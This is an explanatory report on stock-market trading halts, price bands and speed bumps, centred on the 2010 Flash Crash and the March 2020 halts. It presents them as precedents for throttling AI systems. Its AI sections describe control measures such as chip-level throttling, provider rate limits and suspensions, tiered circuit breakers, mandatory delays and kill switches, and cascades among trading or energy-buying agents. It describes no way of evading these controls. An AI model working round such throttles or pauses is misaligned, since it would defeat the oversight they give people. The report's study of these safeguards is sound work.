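# Stock market circuit breakers and trading speed bumps as precedents for AI throttling

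## What are trading halts, price bands and speed bumps, and why are they compared with AI throttling?

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses stock trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. The United States has two kinds. A market-wide halt stops trading in all stocks, while a price band keeps one stock within a range of prices and pauses trading in it if its price stays at the edge of that range. A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange deliberately adds to orders without halting trading. US markets adopted their first circuit breaker in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost more than 20 percent in a day. The MIT finance professor Chen explains to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators wanted a pause in which people could gather information instead of selling in a panic.

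Computer programs now do much of the trading that people did in 1987, so these rules now restrain machines. Some AI safety researchers cite them as a model for AI throttling, which means reducing the speed, volume or number of running AI systems while keeping some service available. Whether the model fits depends on how the exchanges' rules work.

### The market that the brakes act on

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a number of shares. A trade happens when a new order meets a standing one at a price that suits both sides. *Why do electronic traders cancel orders?* (2020), from the trading firm Citadel, describes the usual ranking, called price-time priority. The best price goes first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest to arrive goes first. This is one reason speed is an advantage, since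 when two firms offer the same price, a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide whose order goes first.

Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell without moving the price far. Suppose a stock last traded at $100 and the order book holds offers to buy 1,000 shares within each dollar below that price. Selling 100 shares barely moves the price, but selling 2,000 at once uses up the offers down to $98.

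Many of the offers in the book come from market makers. NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, following the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes them as firms that stand ready to buy or sell at prices they publish. A market maker earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices, and it loses money when the market moves before it can update its quotes. When prices swing sharply, it therefore has good reason to offer less or stop trading, which removes liquidity from the book just when sellers need it.

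Many market makers are also high-frequency traders, meaning their trading is automated and depends on reacting within milliseconds or less. The term has no precise legal or regulatory definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). According to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), automated trading has improved many measures of liquidity and market quality in normal conditions, though studies have also found that some types may aggravate periods of unusual stress. Any brake on automated trading therefore has a drawback on normal days that has to be weighed against its benefit during periods of stress.

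The same stock trades on many venues, which are exchanges and other trading systems. Investors can also trade the whole market in a single purchase. An index future is a contract that sets a price now for the value of a stock index on a later date. The best known in the United States, the E-mini, follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of stocks, often those of an index, and its own shares trade like a company's. Trading firms keep these prices in line. If the future drops below the value of the stocks, a firm's program buys the future, sells the fund or the stocks, and profits from the difference. This spreads the fall from one market to the next. If only one market restricts trading, sellers can go to the others.

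### What each brake limits

The SEC's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the US rules for trading halts and price bands. The standard example of a speed bump is the one at the US exchange IEX, which sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, as IEX's *The Speed Bump* describes.

| | Market-wide halt | Price band (limit up-limit down) | Speed bump (IEX) |
|---|---|---|---|
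| What triggers it | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | A stock's price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the preceding five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds | Nothing: the delay is always on |
| What it covers | All stocks, together with the linked futures markets | One stock | Orders and messages coming in to one exchange |
| How long it lasts | 15 minutes at 7 or 13 percent, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m.; the rest of the day at 20 percent | Five minutes | 350 microseconds |
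| Who decides | The exchanges write the rule and the SEC approves it; the trigger is automatic | The exchanges write the plan and the SEC approves it; the trigger is automatic | The exchange proposes the delay and the SEC approves it |

Halts and bands measure price moves from a reference price. This price stays the same all day for the market-wide halt, but for the band it follows the stock's price, so a stock that falls slowly enough can lose a lot in an afternoon without reaching the edge of the band. The band's width is 5, 10 or 20 percent for most stocks, and the cheapest stocks have a separate rule.

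Trading halts trigger automatically at thresholds that people set in advance and have since revised. An older SEC bulletin gives thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, measured on the Dow, which remained in force until 2013. Chen told Vereckey that regulators had little guidance on the design and relied largely on intuition and on trial and error. Views on speed bumps have also changed, and exchanges have disagreed about them. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports that the New York Stock Exchange opposed IEX's delay before it sought permission for one of equal length.

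### How a small fall becomes a large one

Trading halts and price bands guard against cascades, in which each automated action triggers further actions by other systems and a small shock grows. Forced selling is the simplest example. Some investors buy shares with borrowed money, and their lenders require them to sell when the price drops. Others leave standing instructions to sell below a certain price. In both cases, a program carries out the sale whether or not anything is wrong with the company.

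Suppose the stock is at $100 again, with offers to buy 1,000 shares within each dollar below, and every $1 fall forces holders to sell 800 shares. An investor who is not forced to sell chooses to sell 2,000 shares, and the price drops to $98. That $2 fall forces the sale of 1,600 more shares, which takes the price to $96.40. This further fall of $1.60 forces out 1,280 shares, and the price goes to $95.12, then to $94.10, and so on. Each fall is 0.8 times the size of the one before, so the falls add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 dollars. The stock settles at $90, whereas the first sale alone would have taken it only to $98.

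That is the mild case, because it assumes that buyers stay. If market makers withdraw orders until the book holds only 800 shares per dollar, each round is as large as the last and the total has no limit. If the book holds only 500, each round is 1.6 times the one before. The fall then ends only when someone outside the chain decides that the stock is cheap and buys. Such buyers usually exist, since the company is worth what it was a minute ago, but they need time to notice the fall and check that no bad news caused it.

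A price band interrupts the cascade in the fourth round. If the rounds follow one another within seconds, the five-minute average is still close to $100, and a 5 percent band forbids trades below $95. By the time the price reaches $95, the fall has forced the sale of 4,000 shares in addition to the original 2,000, and buyers have taken 5,000 of them, leaving 1,000 unsold. After 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The forced sellers still have to sell, but the band gives them more time to find buyers. If buyers take the remaining 1,000 shares at $95, the price falls no further, no new forced sales follow and the cascade ends. If no buyers appear, the stock reopens at a lower price and the cascade can start again.

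The market-wide halt depends on the whole index, so this one stock's fall would not trigger it. If every stock in the S&P 500 went through the rounds described here without price bands, the index would fall more than 7 percent in the sixth round, enough to trigger the halt. A slower decline can trigger it even with the bands in place, because their reference prices move down with the stocks. The halt stops trading in stocks and futures together, so the selling cannot move from one to the other while people look for the cause.

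IEX's speed bump would do almost nothing at this stage. Adding 350 microseconds to each of six rounds comes to about two thousandths of a second, which is too short for a person to step in. Bollerman, then an IEX executive, puts a single delay at a thousandth of the time it takes to blink in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*. The delay is meant to prevent trades at out-of-date prices. While an incoming order travels through the coil, the exchange receives the latest prices from other venues without the delay and updates its own. If that protection encouraged buyers to leave more offers in the book before the first round, there would be more to absorb a cascade.

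### From orders to AI systems

Throttling an AI system can happen in the chip or at the company that runs the model. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose chip controls that restrict memory resources while the chip is working. The system then either takes much longer to produce output of the same quality, leaving time for an investigation, or maintains its speed by running a weaker model. They consider a complete shutdown too drastic as a general response because many threats do not require one and it would disrupt every other job on the same machine.

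*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, lists measures a provider can take, in order of increasing severity: limiting the rate at which a customer sends requests, suspending the customer, retiring a version of the model, and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. Limiting the rate is throttling in the ordinary sense. Suspending one customer while others keep their access resembles halting trading in a single stock. Closing the platform goes beyond throttling because it ends service for everyone.

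The argument for borrowing safeguards from stock exchanges starts with speed. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that autonomous AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them as they act and must put guardrails in place beforehand. They cite high-frequency trading as an economy that already runs faster than people can react, though its programs are far simpler than AI agents, and the crash of May 6, 2010 as a warning.

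Cascades can also happen outside stock markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes one among AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions with little human direction. In its example, many households let such agents choose their energy supplier. When one supplier lowers its price slightly, a large number of agents immediately switch to it. Swamped with new customers, the supplier raises its price, and the agents all move to the next cheapest, which does the same. No single agent has made a mistake. Reid and colleagues regard flash crashes and bank runs as familiar, but they consider it new that loops this fast and large could appear outside high-frequency trading.

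Proponents of AI throttling reason that if the problem is similar to the one in stock markets, the remedy should be similar too. The pause has to be automatic, because the chain of events would be over before a person understood it. It should be graded, first slowing the fastest agents and stopping everything only if that fails, because most of the activity that a general stop interrupts is harmless. It should also be temporary, so that a false halt, triggered when nothing was wrong, interrupts service for only minutes. The people who set the trigger can then err somewhat on the side of caution.

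*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents deal with one another. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England asked whether financial markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches (controls that cancel a system's open actions and block new ones) in case faulty AI models cause a trading meltdown.

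Besides tiered circuit breakers, Reid and colleagues recommend a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, so that providers, regulators and other agents have longer to respond. This delay works like a speed bump but is meant to serve the purpose of a halt. At IEX, a delay of 350 microseconds is enough because only a computer updating a price has to respond. A regulator would need at least minutes, and an agent that waited minutes before every purchase would lose much of the speed for which people use it.

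## What happened in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, and what stopped the fall?

On May 6, 2010, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes, then regained most of the loss almost as quickly. The market-wide halt did not trigger. During the fall, the Chicago exchange where E-mini futures trade automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, and their price began to rise soon afterwards. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, has since urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

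The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published in September 2010 by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

### The fall, from 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 percent, and standing buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

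At 2:32 a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge, so if the shares the company held lost value, the futures it had sold would make up some of the loss. The staffs withheld the company's name, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When the company made a sale of this size within the previous year, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

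High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms rarely hold a position for long, and after building up about 3,300 contracts they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold exchange-traded funds or shares to offset them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:45 few investors wanted to buy contracts and keep them, so the high-frequency traders sold them to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, told a conference that his economists called this "hot potato volume", according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, enough for little more than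 1,000 contracts, while the mutual fund's program had been selling an average of about 2,700 a minute. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

A second shortage of buyers then developed in individual stocks. Many market makers had built pauses into their own trading systems, and the sudden price moves triggered them. Staff at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told regulators they had worried about faulty price data, their own risk limits, and a catastrophe they had not yet heard of. Some firms offered to trade only at worse prices, and others withdrew from the market.

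Each of these private pauses was a sensible precaution for the firm that used it, but they removed buyers from the market while leaving sellers free to continue. An exchange's pause stops both sides at once, which matters more than how long the pause lasts.

### Why selling by volume fed on itself

Traders often hide a large order by selling a fixed share of the trading volume, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. That assumption fails when the same contracts are changing hands repeatedly, because every resale counts as volume even though nobody new has agreed to hold the contracts.

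Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute throughout. A program set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in its first minute. If the buyers keep them, total volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. If each contract is instead resold five times before someone keeps it, the 900 contracts add 5,400 to the volume, and the program sells 1,386. The table shows the program's first four minutes.

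| Resales of each contract | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 |
| 15 | 900 | 2,196 | 4,062 | 6,750 |

In the table, each minute's volume is 10,000 contracts plus the program's sales, with each contract counted once when the program sells it and again each time it is resold. With no resales, the program levels off at about 990 contracts a minute and takes an hour and a quarter to sell 75,000. With five resales per contract, it levels off at about 1,960 a minute and finishes in 40 minutes. At just over ten resales, each contract sold adds about 11 to the volume, and because the program sells 9 percent of volume, it then has about one more contract to sell. Above that number of resales, the program sells faster every minute until it runs out of contracts or someone switches it off.

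In the real market, high-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth on quiet days too, so nobody can attribute all of the resale to one seller. But in those 14 seconds they traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so volume had become a very poor guide to how much buyers would absorb. The program also sped up, selling about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes.

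A limit on price or time would have broken this loop. For example, selling the 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would have meant selling 250 a minute, regardless of trading volume.

### The five-second pause

The exchange's safeguard, called stop logic, pauses trading when the latest price would trigger a series of stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell below a certain price) that would push the price outside a fixed range. For the E-mini, that range was 6 points either way, or about 0.6 percent at the time, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Stop logic acts before the cascade begins, while US market-wide halts and price bands respond to a fall that has already happened. Neither approach requires the exchange to know who is selling or why.

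The condition was met at 2:45:28, with the E-mini at 1056. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen nearly 4 percent to 1097, as Duffy (2010), CME Group's chairman, told the Senate. The gap between buying and selling prices also quickly returned to normal, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*.

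CME Group credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the rally, but it has an interest in that conclusion because the safeguard is its own product. SEC and CFTC (2010) staff were more guarded, writing in slides for a joint meeting that the rebound "begins with" the pause, which is a statement about timing. Their September findings add that selling pressure eased somewhat during the five seconds and that buying interest increased.

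The pause probably helped. Prices had been falling for 13 minutes and began to rise within seconds of it. The pause also gave trading firms' computers time, while selling was halted, to replace the buy offers that sellers had used up.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Stop logic triggers only when prices are falling very fast and few offers to buy remain. By then, the fall has also made the contract cheap enough to attract bargain hunters. If such falls usually reverse by themselves, a pause will come just before the recovery even if it has no effect.

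If the five-second pause stopped the fall, it did so by bringing buyers back, not by restraining the mutual fund's selling program. The pause removed at most about a twelfth of a minute's trading volume, and the program then sold more than twice as fast as before while the price rose.

Individual stocks had no such pause, and most of them were also back near their earlier prices by 3:00 p.m. This suggests a recovery was possible without one, but the stocks are not an independent test, because the rising futures price gave arbitrage firms a reason to buy them.

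A better test would compare how prices moved after many such pauses with how they moved after similar falls that narrowly missed the trigger. Stop logic had already triggered in the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008, so researchers could include those pauses. The evidence from one afternoon makes it reasonable to believe that the pause helped, but is not enough to estimate how much.

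### Why the stock market's own brakes did not stop the fall

Stocks kept falling after the futures price had begun to recover. At 2:47 p.m. the Dow stood at 9,872.57, down 9.16 percent from the previous day's close, according to Senate testimony by then SEC chairman Schapiro (2010). The first threshold for a market-wide halt was a 10 percent drop at the time.

Even a slightly larger fall would not have halted trading, because it came too late in the day. Under NYSE's published timetable, a 10 percent fall before 2:00 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, one between 2:00 and 2:30 stopped it for 30 minutes, and one after 2:30 did not stop it at all. At 2:47, only a 20 percent fall would have triggered a halt, and it would have closed the market for the rest of the day.

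If a halt had triggered at 2:47, it would also have stopped trading just as the recovery was starting. The SEC chairman said the Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The rule's designers had in mind a decline lasting hours, like the one in October 1987.

The New York Stock Exchange also had a brake for single stocks. When a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange suspended automatic trading in it so that more offers could arrive. Other venues kept trading the same stock at full speed. US rules allowed them to bypass a price that was not immediately available, so orders that would have waited in New York went elsewhere, often to venues with fewer buyers.

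According to the preliminary report by the regulators' staffs, some market participants believed this slow mode had deepened the fall by sending orders away from the exchange with the most buyers. Others believed the extra offers it attracted had absorbed some of the selling.

CME Group took the first view and cited Procter & Gamble, Accenture and 3M as examples. Procter & Gamble entered the slow mode at 2:45:52 and reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. Accenture entered it at 2:46:10 and traded at one cent at 2:47:54. 3M does not fit this view, because by CME Group's own times it reached its low almost five minutes before its slow mode began. The other two are consistent with the view but don't prove it, because many stocks were falling in those minutes whether or not New York had slowed them.

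New York's slow mode was a weak design because it covered only one of the many venues where a stock could trade. The E-mini, by contrast, trades on one exchange, so when that exchange paused it, nobody could sell the same contract elsewhere, although close substitutes such as exchange-traded funds kept trading. From 2010 the exchanges adopted pauses that applied to a stock on every venue at once, and limit up-limit down later replaced them.

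### The cancelled trades

According to the preliminary report, about 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their price at 2:40. The rest fell further, and some traded at a penny.

Those prices came from stub quotes. Market makers had to post both a buying and a selling price at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Normally, orders are filled at better prices and never reach a stub quote. Once the better offers had gone, automatic orders traded at the stub prices.

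Stop-loss orders made this worse. Suppose an investor owned a share worth $40 and had left an instruction to sell if it fell to $35. At that point, many such instructions become orders to sell at any available price, so an investor who wanted to limit the loss to $5 could receive one cent.

After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60 percent or more away from the stock's 2:40 price. The agreement covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. About 70 percent of the securities that had fallen that far were exchange-traded funds.

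Officials chose the 60 percent cutoff after the crash. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who had sold for $17 did not. Cancellations also put buyers at risk. If a firm bought 1,000 of these shares at $10 and sold them a minute later at $30, the exchanges would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The firm would then have to buy 1,000 shares at the recovered price of $40 to deliver them, losing $10,000 on a trade that had seemed to earn $20,000. Market makers told regulators that this risk was one reason they had withdrawn. The prospect of cancellations therefore helped keep away buyers who could have limited the fall, mainly because nobody knew the cutoff in advance.

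The exchanges could cancel trades because they had a complete record of them and could return both the money and the shares. Few actions an AI agent takes outside a market would be as easy to reverse.

### The dispute over causes

According to the September findings, the chain of events began with the mutual fund's program. CME Group objected the next day, saying that the order was legitimate, that it made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini trading, and that the program sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising. The staffs' own figures confirm the last point.

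Nanex, a firm that collects and analyses market data, argued that the program placed its offers slightly above the market price and waited for buyers, so it never forced the price down by accepting lower bids. Nanex attributed the collapse to bursts of aggressive selling by other traders from about 2:42:44, which in its view overloaded the systems that distribute prices.

Nanex's point that the program's offers waited for buyers weakens the claim that it drove the price down directly, but those offers still took up demand that other sellers could have sold to. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, between 2:32 and 2:45 investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those who were building up holdings bought about 50,000. The program accounts for 35,000 of those sales, and without it the remaining 45,000 would have been fewer than the purchases.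 This comparison is rough, because buyers might have bought less if prices had stayed higher, but the program probably contributed to the fall. When it started, the market had already lost more than half of its offers to buy.

Another disagreement concerns the role of high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. In the paper's 2014 version, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. For example, if only a few offers to buy remain at 1060, a fast trader can sell to those buyers just before the price falls, then offer to buy back at a lower price. A slower market maker who also wanted to sell at 1060 must then accept the lower price or keep the contracts.

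Kirilenko and colleagues compared May 6 with the three days before it. In the version of their paper published in 2017, they emphasised that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Trading that does little harm when long-term buyers are plentiful can therefore speed up a fall when they are scarce. A safeguard designed to detect unusual conduct by individual firms might not have flagged these traders, whereas stop logic responded to the state of the whole order book.

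In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. Prosecutors valued these orders at $170 million to $200 million and said they made up between 20 and nearly 30 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini's order book. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

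His guilty plea established that he had broken the law, not that he had caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on other days without a crash. His false orders probably made an unsettled market look more one-sided than it was, but they cannot explain why, five minutes after he removed them, the real offers to buy had almost disappeared.

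## How do market-wide halts work, and did they calm the market in March 2020?

On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, and the US had no rule for halting the whole market. Much of the selling came from computer programs following a strategy called portfolio insurance.

The strategy tries to cap an investor's losses by selling as prices fall. For example, a pension fund with $100 million sets a floor of $90 million. It keeps its stock holding at five times what it can afford to lose, so it starts with $50 million in stocks and the rest in cash. If stocks then fall 4 percent, the fund loses $2 million and can afford to lose only $8 million more, so its program sells a sixth of its shares, cutting the holding from $48 million to $40 million. When many funds do this at once, their sales can push prices down further and trigger more selling. The funds mostly sold index futures,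 which cost less to trade than hundreds of separate stocks, and arbitrage carried the fall into the stock market.

The following January, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, argued for a planned time-out because disorder had already caused unplanned interruptions to trading in October. The commission preferred rules written in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It also concluded that stocks, options and futures form one market, according to WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination*.

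The exchanges did not accept the idea immediately. Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed with much of the commission's analysis but did not endorse new circuit breakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel's Crash Analysis*. Within two months, his exchange instead adopted its own curb, which barred index arbitrage from its electronic order system when the Dow moved 50 points.

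### How the thresholds changed

The SEC approved the first market-wide rules on October 19, 1988, exactly one year after the crash. The table follows the history in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Approved | Index | Falls that trigger a halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (then 12 and 19 percent) | One hour; two hours |
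| 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 30 minutes; one hour |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4 and 8.5 percent) | 30 minutes; one hour |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10, 20 and 30 percent | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the size and time of the fall |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7, 13 and 20 percent | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; the rest of the day |

Thresholds set in points are flawed because they tighten as the market rises. By October 27, 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.54 percent of the Dow. The index had fallen that far by 2:36 p.m., about five hours into the trading day, and trading stopped for the first time under the rules. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, about seven times its average pace before the halt. A second halt at 3:30 closed the market for the day because less than an hour of trading remained.

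SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low. The Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff saw little sign of a shortage of buyers. The rule had halted trading on a bad day even though the market had not broken down. Because the two thresholds were close together, the first halt may also have led to more selling once trading resumed, since traders who expected a second halt had a reason to sell before it.

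The exchanges then widened the thresholds so much that the crash of 2010 did not reach them, and narrowed them afterwards. Each revision corrected the error exposed by the latest episode, and the working group says it does not claim "surgical precision".

### The present rule in index points

The S&P 500 closed at 6,910.39 on Friday, November 20, 2026, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). The three thresholds for the following Monday were therefore 6,426.66, 6,012.04 and 5,528.31.

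If the index had dropped to 6,426 at 10:12 that Monday morning, trading in all stocks and stock options would have stopped until 10:27. A further drop to 6,100 would not have stopped trading again, because the 7 percent halt can happen only once a day. A drop to 6,012 would have stopped trading for another 15 minutes. If the index had first reached 6,426 or 6,012 at 3:25 p.m. or later, trading would have continued. This cut-off leaves at least 20 minutes between the end of a halt and the normal close at 4:00. A drop to 5,528 at any time of day would have ended trading for the day.

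The rule applies only to single-day falls. The S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent over the week that ended on November 20 without triggering a halt. The index fell 4.36 percent on November 5, its worst day since April 2025 (finanzen.at, *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day*, 2026), but that was still well short of the first threshold.

The company that publishes the index recalculates it every second, and a central data service compares each value with the thresholds. When the index crosses a threshold, the service alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in the stocks they list. In March 2020 this process worked for more than 9,000 securities.

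When a stock trading halt looked likely, staff at the New York Stock Exchange opened a phone conference with the other markets. Once CME Group's staff heard the halt announced, they also stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute after each trigger. About 4,400 futures contracts traded in those gaps. CME Group let the trades stand, while the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades of their own. Since October 2020, futures have reopened after ten minutes, five minutes before stocks, so that their price can guide buyers and sellers of shares.

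The market-wide halt rule tracks the index only from 9:30 a.m., when the main session opens, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group. Some shares trade earlier, without a market-wide halt. Index futures trade overnight under price limits instead: 7 percent in either direction, with a further moving limit of 3.5 percent. These limits forbid trades at prices beyond them but allow trading to continue at prices within them.

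The overnight limit on futures was 5 percent until October 2020, when CME Group widened it to match the threshold for stocks. Futures had fallen to the old limit before three of the four halts of March 2020, and from then on their price could not show how much lower sellers were willing to go. Unlike the halt, the limit also applies to rises. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGape reported in *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) that Nasdaq-100 futures rose to the limit shortly before the opening on November 23, 2026.

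Thresholds that suit daytime trading may be too tight for the evening, when there are fewer offers and small orders move prices further. The Korea Exchange opened an evening session for about 2,700 stocks in September 2026. On the first evening, its two-minute pauses for single stocks triggered 1,637 times, compared with 400 during the day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*.

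### Why a pause might bring buyers back

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) makes the best-known theoretical case for halts. It starts with investors who want to buy after a fall but do not know what price they will get, because when orders flood in, the price can move a long way before an investor's order trades.

Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $100 and sees that it last traded at $90. If she could be sure of paying $90, she would gain $10 a share. If she is instead equally likely to pay $76 or $104, the average is still $90, but she may pay more than the share is worth, so if she is cautious she buys fewer shares or none. Other buyers do the same. With fewer buyers in the market, the next wave of sales moves the price further, which makes the price even less certain for later buyers.

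A pause can break this loop if the exchange uses it to collect orders and publish the imbalance between buying and selling. Buyers who see a large surplus of shares for sale can respond before trading resumes. The pause then ends with a reopening auction, which matches the collected orders at one price. On this account, a halt works more by informing buyers than by calming people, so it would do little good if the exchange kept the orders hidden.

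Connault (2020), an analysis for the exchange IEX, describes one such collection of orders. Near the end of the halt on March 9, 2020, Nasdaq's order book for a large exchange-traded fund held buy orders at up to $205 and sell orders at as little as $187. Supply and demand balanced at about $193, with roughly 25,000 shares on each side. In an auction at that price, a buyer willing to pay $205 would pay only $193, and a seller willing to accept $187 would also receive $193.

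Investors can already avoid paying $104 by naming the highest price they will pay, but they then risk overpaying if bad news arrives. If the news cuts the share's value to $80, faster traders will sell to an investor at her stated $90 before she can withdraw the offer. Fear of this keeps such offers out of a falling market too.

A stronger objection is that computers now show traders the price of a trade almost at once, so the uncertainty in the model has shrunk since 1991. But some of it has taken other forms. In 2010, market makers withdrew partly because they distrusted the price data and did not know which trades the exchanges would later cancel. A pause can help with the data problem by giving firms time to check prices, but only a clear rule about cancellations can remove the doubt about which trades will stand.

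If the theory is right, a reopening should bring in buyers, above all for the stocks that have fallen furthest.

### The four halts of March 2020

The 7 percent halt triggered four times in eight trading days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The percentages in the table are falls from the previous close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01 percent | 7.6 percent |
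| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58 percent | 9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18 percent | 12 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83 percent | 5.2 percent |

The March 2020 halts did not calm the market in the sense of ending its fall. On all four days, the index fell further after the halt, though it never reached the second threshold.

Three of the March 2020 halts came within six minutes of the opening, so they are poor examples of a halt slowing a cascade of selling. On March 16 most stocks in the index had not yet held their opening auction, so the halt mainly delayed the start of the day. The selling had built up overnight, when the rule was not in operation. Only the March 18 halt interrupted a fall that had developed during normal trading.

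The halt on March 9 also came late, because the index that triggers it was using outdated prices. Until a stock first trades in the main session, the index counts it at the previous day's closing price. Connault found that 169 of the 369 index stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not traded by 9:30:03, because that exchange opens stocks partly by hand. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.6 percent, although a large fund that tracks it had passed a 7 percent fall at about 9:10. With up-to-date prices for every stock, the halt would have begun at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier.

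During the halt, some traders had more information than others. Exchanges sold detailed data feeds that continued to show new orders, while the consolidated public feed carried almost no updates. If halts work by informing buyers, only firms that paid for the detailed feeds got that benefit. Nasdaq began publishing the balance of auction orders only five minutes before the reopening, and new orders jumped when it did. The jump fits the view that buyers and sellers wait for information, although it may also reflect programs written to respond to Nasdaq's updates.

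Connault also asks whether computers need a 15-minute halt. They can run an auction much faster, so the length makes sense only if people use the time. He saw large groups of orders disappear together while nothing else was happening, which may mean that people had intervened, but he leaves the question to traders.

### What the studies found

The exchanges' working group produced the most detailed evidence, at the SEC's request. Its members represented the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, with advisers from six financial firms, including Citadel Securities and BlackRock. It measured how far quoted prices moved from one second to the next, and compared the four halt days with January 2020, a quiet month, and with the other days in the turbulent period from February 24 to May 1.

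Quoted prices moved more on the halt days than in either period, but the movement subsided quickly after trading reopened. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. After most reopenings, more stocks hit the upper edge of their price bands than the lower edge, so the sharpest moves were mostly rebounds. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm".

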